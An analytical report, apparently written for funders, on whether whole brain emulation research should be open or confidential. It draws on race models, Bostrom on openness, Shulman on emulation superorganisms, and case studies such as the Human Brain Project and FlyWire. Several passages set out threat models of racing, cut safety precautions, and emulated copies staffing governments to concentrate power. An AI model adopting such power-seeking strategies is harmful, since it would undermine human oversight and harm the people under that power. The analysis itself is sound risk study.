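| Last to be ready | Share of scenarios | Share with the older price data | What the arrival would be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 56% | 32% | Animal emulations give plenty of warning, and the first human ones are expensive |
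| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% | A breakthrough may come suddenly, and computers may already be cheap enough for huge numbers |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% | Many emulations may be copies of a few people |

If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the budget *B* has only just become large enough for one emulation, so a million dollars buys 1,000,000/*B* of one, which is between a thousandth and one. Sandberg thought emulations would begin to compete with human workers when one cost roughly a million dollars. If hardware has been ready for years, this limit no longer applies. In some scenarios, a million dollars would buy billions of emulations, though Sandberg was unsure how plausible these scenarios were.

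Funding for scanning and neuroscience therefore makes a gradual arrival more likely, because it helps both to be ready before computers become very cheap. Open funding should help more than confidential funding, since other groups can build on published maps and recordings. The model doesn't represent openness, though, and its budget covers only computing. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a project with ten times the budget would have enough hardware only about six and a half years sooner.

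Hardware may already be ahead of brain mapping. The Fudan group has run a model with as many neurons as a human brain, while detailed mapping of human tissue is nowhere near that scale. But at the forum post's prices, a million dollars would pay for only 12 to 50 hours of a single emulation. The price would have to halve ten times to reach $20 to $80 an hour, comparable to a wage. Until then, an early emulation would be too expensive to replace many workers, so the argument for reaching emulation sooner still has some force.

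But faster progress would leave less time to write laws that protect emulated people, and it might help AI developers before any emulation existed. According to the forum post, forecasts for emulation and human-level AI also have essentially no overlap. In its forecast, AI comes first and emulation could follow several years later, presumably with AI doing much of the research. In that case, publishing a dataset now might bring emulation forward very little. The argument for speed is a good reason not to slow down ordinary brain mapping by keeping it secret, but it is too weak to justify publishing something that would otherwise look dangerous.

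### Scanning brains before understanding them

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. They consider this claim weaker and more dependent on the scenario.

It might help to have scans of many people before anyone works out how to run one. If archives already held ten thousand people's scans, the first emulations could be people from many countries, with different skills and loyalties. If only one scan existed, everyone would be running copies of the same person, and whoever controlled that scan would have enormous influence. The copies might also share a weakness that an attacker could exploit in all of them.

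Early scanning can conflict with a gradual arrival. If scanning finishes long before neuroscience, the breakthrough may come suddenly, and computers may be cheap by then. A funder gets the advantages of both only if the scans come early, understanding follows fairly soon, and hardware is still the limit. Since Eckersley and Sandberg have less confidence in the claim about scanning, a funder probably shouldn't delay neuroscience to collect more scans first.

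It may not be possible to develop emulation without also producing neuroscience that AI developers could use. Sandberg noted that better scanning is likely to speed up neuroscience, and publishing the scans would presumably strengthen that effect. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* gives reasons to doubt that a project could copy a brain without trying to understand it. To get a copy running, the team would have to test small pieces and build models of neurons, so it would still produce partial results useful to AI developers. The team could leave out the slow changes behind learning and model only fast electrical signals. By the post's estimate, such a model would be accurate for perhaps 30 seconds but not for ten minutes, and it would be unable to learn or form new long-term memories.

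For an open funder, the claim supports paying for scanning early and at several institutions, but not publishing human scans. Variety comes from many donors and custodians, whereas a single published scan could become the one everybody copies.

### What carries over from open AI

Nick Bostrom considered the same question for AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good and the long-term effects to involve difficult trade-offs.

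In the short term, publishing software and ideas lets more people use them at very little cost. Bostrom expected only a small gain in AI, because so much was already public. The same reasoning applies to brain mapping, but the gain could be larger wherever a laboratory still keeps a useful tool to itself. His optimism about faster AI is harder to apply to emulation, because it rested mainly on economic benefits across many industries. A partly finished emulation project offers little beyond scientific knowledge and perhaps better ways to test drugs.

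In the long run, companies may invest less in research if a rule forces them to share the results. A donor who chooses openness doesn't create that problem to the same extent. Bostrom thought it plausible that a philanthropic funder would speed up progress more through open science, at least for theory and methods rather than products that compete with commercial ones. Maps and tracing tools mostly count as theory and methods. But he also cited an economic model in which free research drives out more commercial research than it replaces. A funder should consider this before paying for an open version of something a company already sells.

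Bostrom added that good AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publications build their reputations. This preference probably matters more for emulation, where a confidential project would recruit from a field of perhaps 500 people.

Bostrom's main long-term worry was that openness would bring competitors closer together, so the leader could no longer pause to work on safety, or accept a slower but safer system, without losing the lead. An emulation project would also need time before copying an emulation, though for different work. Bostrom was concerned with how to make an AI do what its designers intend. A faithful emulation would start with the motives of the person whose brain it copies, so its makers would need to check that it was faithful and wasn't suffering. They can't finish those checks before the emulation exists, so losing the option to pause would be just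 as serious.

Openness also changes who is likely to win. If everyone has the same AI software, the remaining advantages are computing power and data. Bostrom thought that openness favours governments and others who are already rich when computing is the bottleneck, and gives small groups a better chance when the bottleneck is a final clever idea. The small-group case fits emulation less well, because a group with the idea would still need a scan, and preparing, slicing and imaging a human brain takes months and expensive equipment. But if somebody publishes a scan that only needs the right software, a small group could still win.

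Bostrom's concern about the welfare of digital minds applies most directly to emulation, because emulated people are the kind of worker he had in mind. He feared that if there were many independent operators, each would keep adding digital workers until the last one earned only what it cost to run. If one country protected these workers, their owners could move them to another. Publishing the software would make that competition more likely.

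Bostrom was more confident about the benefits of outside scrutiny. Developers get constant feedback about whether a system performs well but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. He therefore favoured openness about safety methods, goals and governance. An emulation team could similarly hear its emulation talk and still be wrong about how faithful it was. His recommendation applies to emulation almost unchanged, since a project can publish how it tests for fidelity and suffering, and who has authority to stop a run.

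Bostrom also considered starting open and closing later. Information published early would probably have spread anyway by the time it became dangerous, so early openness adds little risk. But a project that can close at any time can't credibly promise to share the benefits. He mentioned that openness was part of OpenAI's brand, but the company now keeps its leading models closed.

An emulation funder can reduce this problem by deciding at the start what will remain open and what won't. It can release maps and tools under irrevocable licences, and announce that any runnable human emulation will stay unpublished until independent reviewers judge that operators can secure it. Other groups would then know what they could rely on, and the funder couldn't later invent a security excuse for withholding the maps.

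## How secrecy affects racing and the concentration of power

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI to examine how a close race affects safety. Secrecy matters in the model because publishing can change how far ahead the leader is and what each team knows about its rivals.

### A model of a race

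Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs.

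Suppose there are two teams who know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which gives it an expected value of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s* × (1 − *e*). The second team has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

*s* × (1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

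When *e* is greater than *d*, the leader chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, and the risk of disaster is 1 − *d*/*e*. With a lead (*d*) of 0.3 and an enmity (*e*) of 1, safety is 0.3 and the risk is 0.7. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 0.4. When *e* is no greater than *d*, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. The percentages below, calculated from their formulas, are useful for comparing situations but shouldn't be read as forecasts.

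| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *µ* | Risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

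The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When every team's capability is public, even a strong leader cuts precautions if another strong team is close behind. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low, as in the last row.

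### What this suggests about publishing emulation research

Applying Armstrong and colleagues' model to brain emulation is an inference, because they don't discuss the technology. If the leading team publishes its methods, the second team can copy them and the lead shrinks. In the model, if publication cuts the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 while enmity stays at 0.5, the leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the risk of disaster doubles to 0.8.

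Openness could also lower enmity, because a team that expects to share the benefits has less to lose if a rival wins. Since the risk depends on *d*/*e*, it stays the same if the lead and the enmity shrink in the same proportion. In this example, enmity would have to fall a long way, to about 0.17, to bring the risk back to 0.4. Nobody knows how much publishing a paper reduces enmity.

A funder could try to lower enmity without giving up the lead. It could require the team to share any income from an emulation, or give rival groups a say in how the team uses it, while the team keeps its last few methods confidential. This works only if rivals believe the promises. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust, and a rival who can't see what a confidential project is doing has reason to doubt that it will share anything. They also suggest encouraging teams to merge, which reduces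 the number of competitors.

The effect of publishing also depends on who publishes. If a university outside the race releases a brain map, every team can use it, and the leading team's advantage shrinks only if that team already had something similar. But the map might attract new teams, which usually raises the risk.

The case for secrecy about progress is weaker than the table first suggests. The safest column applies only if teams don't know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Brain emulation is in much the same position now, because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. But a confidential project that finds out will know its own capability, and secrecy will only keep that information from rivals. The realistic choice is therefore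 between the last two columns, which differ by at most 11 percentage points in these examples, sometimes in favour of openness.

*AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the model applies only where the winner gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and each team can go faster by relaxing its precautions. An emulation team could certainly save time this way. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts that a careful team would test its methods on mice, and perhaps monkeys, before scanning a person. Each round of mouse tests would take weeks to months, and a team in a hurry could skip some of them. The post warns that the result might be a person who is "effectively drunk or insane".

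That failure would be terrible for the emulated person but might do the team little harm. In the model, teams take precautions only because they would all lose everything in a disaster. If an emulation team can delete a botched copy and try again, it has less reason to be careful than the teams in the model, even without a rival. Whether the winner would gain a disproportionate share depends on what it could do with its lead.

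### How a lead could become power

In the model, any successful project counts as avoiding disaster, whatever the winner does next. A large lead therefore looks safe even if it lets one group dominate everyone else.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how an employer could save the state of an emulation that was rested and concentrating well, then start a copy from that state for each short task and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thinks this could multiply productivity several times for tasks that take less than an hour. The employer could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the copy that learned best. Ordinary people would resist being deleted, so Shulman expects an advantage for "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

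Employers could select for loyalty in the same way. They could test copies of a saved state in staged situations to see whether any would betray them, and examine the software directly for signs of disloyalty. If the state passed, they could make as many copies as their computers allowed. Experience might gradually change a copy's loyalties, so they would replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work.

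Brain emulation could remove an important check on governments, which normally depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. Shulman suggests that a government could copy the saved states of emulated people billions of times to staff its army, bureaucracy and police, perhaps with one copy to watch each of the other residents. It could use the copies to enforce a liberal constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours adds in *Whole brain emulation* that emulated people wouldn't age or die, so whoever set the rules could keep those rules in place for a very long time.

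The economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of emulations, supplied much of the economics. As Shulman summarises it, people will keep copying a skilled emulation as long as it earns more than the rent on the computer it runs on. Copying lowers wages and raises computer rents until the two are equal. Most jobs then pay less than a biological human needs to live on, while the economy grows extremely fast, perhaps doubling every few weeks.

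If one country's economy doubled every three weeks, a six-month lead would make it about 400 times larger than a rival economy that started at the same size. Actual growth might be much slower, because factories and power stations take time to build. But by Shulman's argument, a substantial difference in growth would be enough to give one country most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might then repeal laws protecting emulations to keep up.

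He also thinks a society of superorganisms might be more willing to go to war. He imagines a first strike that destroys an enemy, followed by retaliation that kills 90 per cent of the attacker's population. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but copies who regarded deletion as routine might accept it, because the lost members could soon be replaced using new hardware.

Copying emulations could also help rivals keep a treaty. Each side would contribute copies of its trusted people to a joint inspection team, which could search both countries for banned work. Afterwards, the inspectors would return to an earlier saved state, so they couldn't take military secrets home. Shulman proposes running the team inside an open-source program, which would let both sides check that nobody had tampered with it. A government that kept all its emulation software secret couldn't offer its rivals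 this assurance.

### Choosing the first person to emulate

If copies of one person might staff a whole government, the choice of that person matters a great deal. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) propose a selection process based partly on how NASA chose astronauts and the Human Genome Project chose DNA donors. The project would advertise worldwide for volunteers aged 21 to 65. Applicants would take long psychological tests, and the best candidates would live with the researchers for as long as the project could afford.

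Feygin and colleagues want to emulate someone compassionate who gets on well with others and has little interest in power. They would exclude people convicted of violent crimes and people with various psychiatric diagnoses. If possible, they would emulate several people from different cultures. They would also prefer a team of AI safety researchers, who might be able to contain one emulation that behaved badly.

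Parts of this proposal are questionable. A personality test can't show how someone would behave with thousands of copies and no equals, and a diagnosis such as bipolar disorder is weak evidence of whether a person would abuse power. Feygin and colleagues also assume that the donor will survive and need lifelong support. Since mapping destroys the brain, donors would more likely be dead or dying, and few would be in their mental prime.

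The rule against emulating staff or relatives is more convincing. The Human Genome Project barred laboratory staff from donating DNA, partly because they might feel pressure to volunteer. Emulation staff could face the same pressure, and their colleagues would struggle to judge them objectively.

A confidential project could hardly advertise worldwide for a donor. It would be more likely to choose someone it already trusted, such as a founder or a senior employee, whom the rule excludes. The public might not learn who had been copied until many copies were at work. A funder could reduce this danger by having an independent panel choose the donor and by publishing the selection criteria, even if the donor's name stayed private.

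The organisation's aims would also influence the choice. Shulman expects the best candidates for productive work to be skilled people whose beliefs make deletion acceptable to them. Such people may not be rare. In a 2009 survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. The survey didn't ask whether they would die for a copy that already existed, as members of a superorganism would have to. Shulman recommends selecting and testing early emulations for benevolence, because their characters could influence everything that followed.

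### What might limit the leader

Replying to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepted that copies of the same person would cooperate somewhat more easily, but he saw no reason to expect this to produce world-spanning organisations. Teams and firms usually maintain shared values better than nations do, and people with identical values can still coordinate badly. Hanson thought property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains with less effort. For example, before being copied, an emulation could agree on what resources each copy would receive and when that copy's life would end.

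He also pointed out that an employer that resets its workers loses what they learn by adapting to different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge that learning into one mind. A rival that lets its workers develop separately could therefore innovate faster. This is a serious problem for a research laboratory staffed from one saved state, but less so for a police force, which can be dangerous without innovating. Hanson's doubts also concern a world power, so they offer limited reassurance to people in a country that a superorganism already controls.

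Loyalty might be harder to guarantee than Shulman suggests. 80,000 Hours notes that human motives might not survive in a strange digital environment, and that humans can be selfish and cruel to begin with. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might change as people do after long-term drug use. Copying would multiply any mistake. If the tests missed a situation in which a saved state would rebel, every copy in that situation would probably rebel too.

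The computing power that emulations need is a more dependable limit on an early leader. Each emulation would have to keep several petabytes of data in memory. At the post's central estimate of 20,000 H100s each, one per cent of the world's AI computing power in its 2027 forecast could run 50 emulations, and all of it could run 5,000. According to the post, they probably couldn't think more than about five times as fast as a person, because thousands of chips would have to exchange results 10,000 times per simulated second. Fifty emulations of brilliant people running at that speed would be valuable to any government, but it would still need its police.

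Competitors can limit the leader's power only if they can catch up. Publishing maps and tools helps them do that, but it also narrows the lead, and a narrower lead made the race more dangerous in the model. A funder therefore can't reduce both the danger of racing and the concentration of power simply by choosing openness or secrecy.

The order of events makes a partial solution possible. The pressure to skip tests is greatest before the first emulation runs, whereas dominating others requires many copies. The funder could let the team keep its final methods confidential until it finishes testing, then require it to share them with several independent institutions before making copies in large numbers. Rivals would know in advance that they would gain access, which should also reduce hostility. The plan depends on the team keeping its promise when it would gain most from breaking it, so another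 institution should probably hold the files from the start.

### If AI arrives first

All of this assumes emulated workers would be worth competing for. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that they wouldn't be, because cheaper AI would already do the work. It predicts human-level AI within 20 years, probably within five to ten. Even with that AI's help, emulation would probably take at least another year. Researchers would have to grow neurons for experiments, test the method on mice and scan a human brain, and faster thinking can't speed up these steps much.

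By the post's estimate, an emulation would cost $8,000 to $40,000 per hour of human work, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. If this is right, the first organisation with large numbers of digital workers will be an AI developer, and keeping emulation research secret would have little effect on who holds power.

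*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 people working on digital minds, AI and related subjects, gives some support to this order of arrival. Caviola and Saad asked which kind of computer system would be the first to have subjective experience. The median respondent gave machine learning a 50 per cent chance, brain simulation 15 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that no such system would ever exist. The question was about experience, so the answers don't show which technology would be more useful or powerful. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably contained too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

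The cost estimate assumes detailed simulation of neurons on current chips at current prices. The post also mentions an estimate that the brain's useful work needs only about a thousandth as much computing. If the price fell in proportion, an emulation would cost around $40 an hour. According to the post, though, a simplified version probably couldn't stay faithful to a person's thinking over months or years. AI would presumably get cheaper too, so cheaper emulations might compete with human workers and still lose to AI.

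According to the post, emulation could arrive meaningfully sooner if it received hundreds of billions of dollars, as AI does, but such funding is unlikely. Sandberg and others debated a plan for a smaller crash programme in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* Such a programme would make the race model more relevant, especially if several governments began one.

AI could also bring emulation closer, as some of Caviola and Saad's respondents pointed out. In that case, the organisation with the best AI might also get the first emulations, adding to its advantage. It might want them for reasons other than cheap labour. A dictator could pay to emulate himself so he could rule indefinitely. At $40,000 an hour, this would cost about $350 million a year, which some governments could easily afford. The post's economic argument doesn't rule this out, because it allows that emulations could be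 valuable when someone needs a particular person.

The post makes its main exception for a global moratorium on more advanced AI. Governments might then want trusted people to do more of the thinking, and emulations would have time to mature. Salamon similarly suggested that emulation might help people build safe AI in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, although she didn't regard emulation as a stable place to stop. The post guesses that there is a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful for safety and a 10 per cent chance that politics would then permit a moratorium, for a combined chance of 1 per cent. It also estimates that spending $100 million before human-level AI exists would bring emulation forward by only about nine days.

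The usefulness of emulations during a moratorium depends largely on whether they are easier to trust than AI. 80,000 Hours thinks they might be, because people have a lot of experience understanding other people. The post counters that developers can inspect an AI system's internal states more easily and will have tested it far more thoroughly. Neither argument is based on evidence from a working emulation. 80,000 Hours also points out that emulating people first might not avoid the danger from AI, because someone could still build a more capable AI later. The world would then have to survive two dangerous transitions.

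The 2026 post also predicts that partial results would speed up AI very little, contrary to the warning in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. It estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3 per cent of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives a speedup of about 0.2 per cent, or less than a day for each year until human-level AI. The post's high estimate is four days.

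That calculation treats emulation funding as an average share of neuroscience, so it is probably a fair guide to the effect of paying for another brain map. But a project that discovered how the cortex learns would be far from average, and the estimate is little help in predicting what would happen if the project's results reached an AI company.

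## Universities and public consortia in the lead

Universities have done much of the published research that emulation depends on, and groups of universities have run some of the largest projects in that research. They suit an open funder because academics already want to publish, and young researchers need papers to get permanent jobs. Rivals review the papers and reanalyse the data, and professors with secure posts can criticise a famous project without risking their income.

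Universities also train people. Philip Shiu built the 2024 fly model as a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley before he worked for Eon Systems. If fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, a grant that trains ten more enlarges the field by at least 2 per cent, whether they stay at universities or join companies.

At universities, papers help a scientist's career much more than maintaining software that other laboratories use. A student who writes a good program for tracing neurons usually leaves after finishing a thesis, and the next student may not be able to repair the program. Grants last a few years, which makes it hard to keep experienced engineers who could earn more in industry.

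Mapping a large brain also takes more people than most professors can hire. Jeff Carroll, who studied Huntington's disease in mice at the University of Washington, faced a similar problem in gene therapy. He moved to a programme at the Allen Institute because his own laboratory was too small to develop a treatment. In KNKX's *We finally know enough about how the brain breaks to focus on* (2026), he explained that research on the necessary scale is difficult with a team of five to ten people, while the institute has hundreds.

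Universities can get around this by forming a consortium. But then somebody has to divide the money among laboratories that all want it.

### The Human Brain Project

Europe's largest attempt to organise laboratories around brain simulation grew out of the Blue Brain Project. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started Blue Brain in 2005 at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, to build a detailed model of a rodent's brain. His team recorded from neurons in slices of young rats' cortex and traced the cells' shapes. They then used software to pack thousands of similar cells into a virtual block of tissue and identify likely connections from where the branches touched.

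In 2015 Blue Brain published a model of a block of about 31,000 neurons with 37 million synapses, of which it had measured only a tiny fraction in real tissue. It later modelled 4.2 million rat neurons, according to Schons (2025) in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. That is roughly 2 per cent of a rat's total, if rats have three times as many neurons as mice. Schons points out that every rodent model still relies on assumptions about wiring, because the largest mapped sample is so small.

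In a 2009 talk in Oxford, Markram said scientists could build a model of a human brain within ten years. In January 2013 the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programmes. The project was to receive about €1 billion over a decade, roughly half from the European Union and the rest from national governments and the participating institutions. The participants would simulate the brain and build databases, supercomputing services, brain-inspired chips and virtual robots.

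The planned budget was huge for neuroscience. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience in the past ten years, so the budget was more than a tenth of that. Scientists outside the project had good reason to care how its leaders used the money.

The quarrel became public in 2014, when the leaders drew up a plan for the next phase that removed cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains perceive, remember and think, from the project's core. On 7 July more than 150 scientists sent an open letter to the Commission, and several hundred others later signed it. The signatories considered the project too narrow, and many thought it far too early to simulate a human brain. They also complained that its leaders made decisions without enough transparency. They asked for an independent review of its science and management, and threatened to boycott the national grants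 attached to the project if the Commission ignored them.

The project's defenders answered that the Commission was paying for a technology programme that was never meant to fund neuroscience in general. This described much of the work reasonably well, but it fit poorly with the public promise to simulate a human brain.

Wolfgang Marquardt, who headed the Jülich research centre in Germany, led a mediation between the two sides. His committee largely agreed with the critics in a report published in March 2015. It found that Markram chaired the bodies that ran the project and also sat on the boards that advised them. Some people who decided how to spend the money also benefited from those decisions. The committee recommended fewer goals, the return of cognitive neuroscience and more independent management. It also blamed the project's leaders and the Commission for raising unrealistic expectations.

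By then the project's board had voted to dissolve the three-person executive committee that Markram led. Katrin Amunts, who maps the human brain at Jülich, became scientific research director in 2016. (Jülich was itself a partner in the project, so neither the mediator nor the new director came from outside it.)

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. Its scientists had produced thousands of papers, a detailed atlas of the human brain, two brain-inspired computing systems and EBRAINS, an online service for sharing research data and models. French doctors were testing whether personalised models of epilepsy patients' brains could guide surgery. The Transmitter lists the project among the initiatives that built much of neuroscience's data infrastructure, but by the time it ended nobody had simulated a human brain in cellular detail.

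Blue Brain continued at EPFL with Swiss government money until the end of 2024. Its team then stopped developing the code in its public repositories and left the old versions online. The Open Brain Institute, a non-profit that Markram helped to found, took over development and offers the models and data through its own platform. Because Blue Brain published much of its code under open licences, other groups can also build on it without asking the institute. It is less certain that many will, since new users have to understand software that a specialised team spent nearly 20 years writing.

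### Two different failures

The Human Brain Project missed its most famous goal because the necessary data didn't exist. Neither better managers nor a company with the same budget could have produced a wiring diagram of a human brain, so the missed goal is weak evidence against universities as leaders. It reflects worse on the Commission, which funded a goal that many specialists thought was impossible.

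The governance failure was avoidable, and it can happen in any consortium whose members divide the funding among themselves. It also made the scientific problem harder to fix, because some of the people best placed to scale back the simulation ran laboratories that depended on it. After the leadership changed, the project moved towards atlases and shared services, which the available data could support.

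Public funding made the dispute much easier to see. Outsiders knew roughly how large the budget was and could find out that cognitive neuroscience had lost its place in the project. They could also complain to a Commission that answers to governments. Their threat of a boycott had some force because the project relied on national grants and Markram couldn't fire most of the signatories. Scientists in a confidential project might have had the same dispute, but their contracts could have stopped them from telling outsiders about it.

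The correction was only partial. The vote against the executive committee came about eight months after the open letter, which is fairly quick for such a large programme. But the Commission had announced a ten-year flagship and had political reasons to keep it going. The critics changed its leaders and direction, but the money stayed in the programme. A private donor who lost confidence might have stopped paying much sooner, though only if someone had told the donor what was wrong.

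A funder can reduce this danger by giving budget decisions to people whose laboratories can't receive any of the money. It can also publish the plan for each phase and invite objections before approving the funding. Both steps would have helped in 2014 whether or not the simulation was feasible.

### How FlyWire shared the work

FlyWire gave its many participants a much more limited job. Scientists at Janelia photographed a female fly's brain and published the images in 2018. A team at Princeton then used software to trace the neurons, but the software sometimes joined two neurons or broke one into pieces. Starting in 2020, Princeton let outside laboratories correct these mistakes in a web browser.

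New members practised on a separate copy before editing the real map. The program recorded who made each correction, so others could check or undo it. In total, 287 researchers from 76 laboratories joined the consortium. Volunteers also helped, including players of Eyewire, an online game about tracing neurons in a mouse's eye. Together with the paid proofreaders, they put in roughly 33 person-years of work.

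Laboratories often hesitate to share unfinished data because a rival might publish first. FlyWire's rules addressed this by treating proofreading as work that deserved credit. Before the map became public, members could see and use neurons that others had corrected, but they were asked to acknowledge those people. Anyone who wanted to publish a study that relied heavily on another group's corrections had to talk to that group first. The edit history helped establish who had done what. People who identified a cell type were also credited by name beside their labels.

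This amounted to an embargo with an exception for people who helped. Scientists who didn't join had to wait until 2023, when the team released the map with its first preprints. The main papers appeared in *Nature* in October 2024. By then anyone could download the data or search it on a website, including each neuron's connections, its cell type and the chemical it was predicted to signal with. The licence made the data free for non-commercial use.

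The arrangement worked well partly because proofreading divides into small tasks. A volunteer in one country can repair a neuron without waiting for a student in another, and a third person can check the repair against the images. Volunteers saved labour, but Princeton still needed paid engineers to run the servers and improve the software, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) provided much of the money.

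Universities and public consortia couldn't map a mouse brain with current methods. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, so proofreading its whole brain would take more than 16,000 years of labour if each neuron took as long to correct as a fly's. Schons estimates that mapping costs about $100 per neuron in small brains and over $1,000 in mice. At those prices, a fly's brain costs around $14 million and a mouse's at least $70 billion. No university can raise that much, so the next large map depends mainly on better software, which academics get little career credit for building.

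### Why openness wasn't enough for OpenWorm

OpenWorm started with a much smaller brain and a complete wiring diagram. Its volunteers publish their code and invite anyone to help. They combined the worm's wiring with a simulated body and models of ion channels, the pores through which electrical current enters and leaves a cell. Schons calls the result remarkable given the limited funding, but says its behaviour is limited and often inaccurate.

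Missing data are the main reason, because the wiring diagram alone isn't enough to simulate the worm's brain. By Schons's figures, researchers can record only about half of the worm's neurons at once. A volunteer who finds a mistake in FlyWire can check the images, but an OpenWorm volunteer who needs the strength of a connection may find that nobody has measured it.

Modelling is also harder to split up. A change to one neuron can alter how the whole worm moves, so somebody has to test all the parts together and decide which changes to keep. That is a full-time job, but most of OpenWorm's contributors worked in their spare time. In 2014 the project raised a little over $120,000 from the public, enough to pay perhaps one engineer for about a year.

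It is hard to say how much more OpenWorm would have achieved with a proper staff. Chinese researchers have since built BAAIWorm, a model in which the simulated brain and body influence each other as the worm moves. Schons describes both models as limited and often inaccurate, which suggests that better data would help more than extra programmers. A funder trying to improve either model should probably pay for new recordings first, then hire a few engineers to use them.

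OpenWorm's openness still had some value, because anyone can look at the code and see how much the model leaves out. Outsiders don't have to trust the project's volunteers about how close they are to a digital worm. A private company that had spent the same years on the problem might have advertised the simulated worm's crawling and said nothing about the missing measurements.

### What scientists tell their funders

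Academics can publish all their results and still be guarded about why they do the work. Robin Hanson attended the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the brain emulation roadmap. In his Overcoming Bias post *Scientists as Parrots*, he described about a dozen people, mostly scientists who scan and model brains. They were excited about emulating larger and larger brain areas, and eventually whole human brains.

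Someone then asked the scientists whether they would like to write a joint statement on how feasible emulation was and how fast it might progress. They worried about their funding. Their research was expensive, they usually described it to funding agencies in other terms, and they expected the agencies to react badly to the phrase "whole brain emulation". Hanson concluded that scientists often tell funders whatever they think funders want to hear.

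A commenter below the post, apparently one of the organisers, wrote, however, that some scientists thought explaining the larger goal would help them get money, and that they already found such work hard to fund, whatever they called it. The commenter added that the organisers wanted to understand the field, not promote it, so they deliberately kept the question of whether emulation was desirable off the agenda.

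This is an informal account of one small meeting almost two decades ago, and attitudes may have changed. The 2025 survey, for example, has "brain emulation" in its title. But scientists still have the incentive Hanson described to present their work in the way funders want, and it can also lead them to play emulation up. In 2007 scientists played down emulation because they thought agencies disliked it. A few years later the Commission wanted ambitious flagships, and Markram won funding by promising to simulate a human brain.

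When scientists hide or exaggerate their hopes for emulation, the funder learns less about what they expect. Their forecasts matter because the case for publishing or withholding a result often depends on how soon someone could build on it. A funder who supports emulation should tell applicants so, and could collect their forecasts anonymously, separately from their applications. Scientists would then have less reason to hide or exaggerate their hopes.

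### Stanford's digital brain

Academics lead the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which receives private money from Mark and Mary Stevens and Clara Wu Tsai. The Transmitter reported in November 2026 that the project's scientific value and feasibility were still in question.

The researchers plan ten rounds of experiments, each adding another kind of mental activity. In the first, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, answer questions that test their memory, and describe what they experienced. They will do this in two kinds of scanner. A powerful MRI machine measures changes in blood flow and locates activity to about a millimetre, but it can't follow rapid changes. A helmet of magnetic sensors times activity to the millisecond but locates it much less precisely. The team was still waiting for its ethics board's approval to recruit participants, according to Chan (2026), in *University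 launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*.

On its project page, Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute promises to share its data, code and standard tests for comparing models. It also promises to share the experimental tasks so that other laboratories can repeat or extend them. The team intends to test its model on data from elsewhere and compare it with simpler models. These commitments should make the project unusually easy to criticise, because outsiders will be able to show if a much simpler program predicts the scans equally well.

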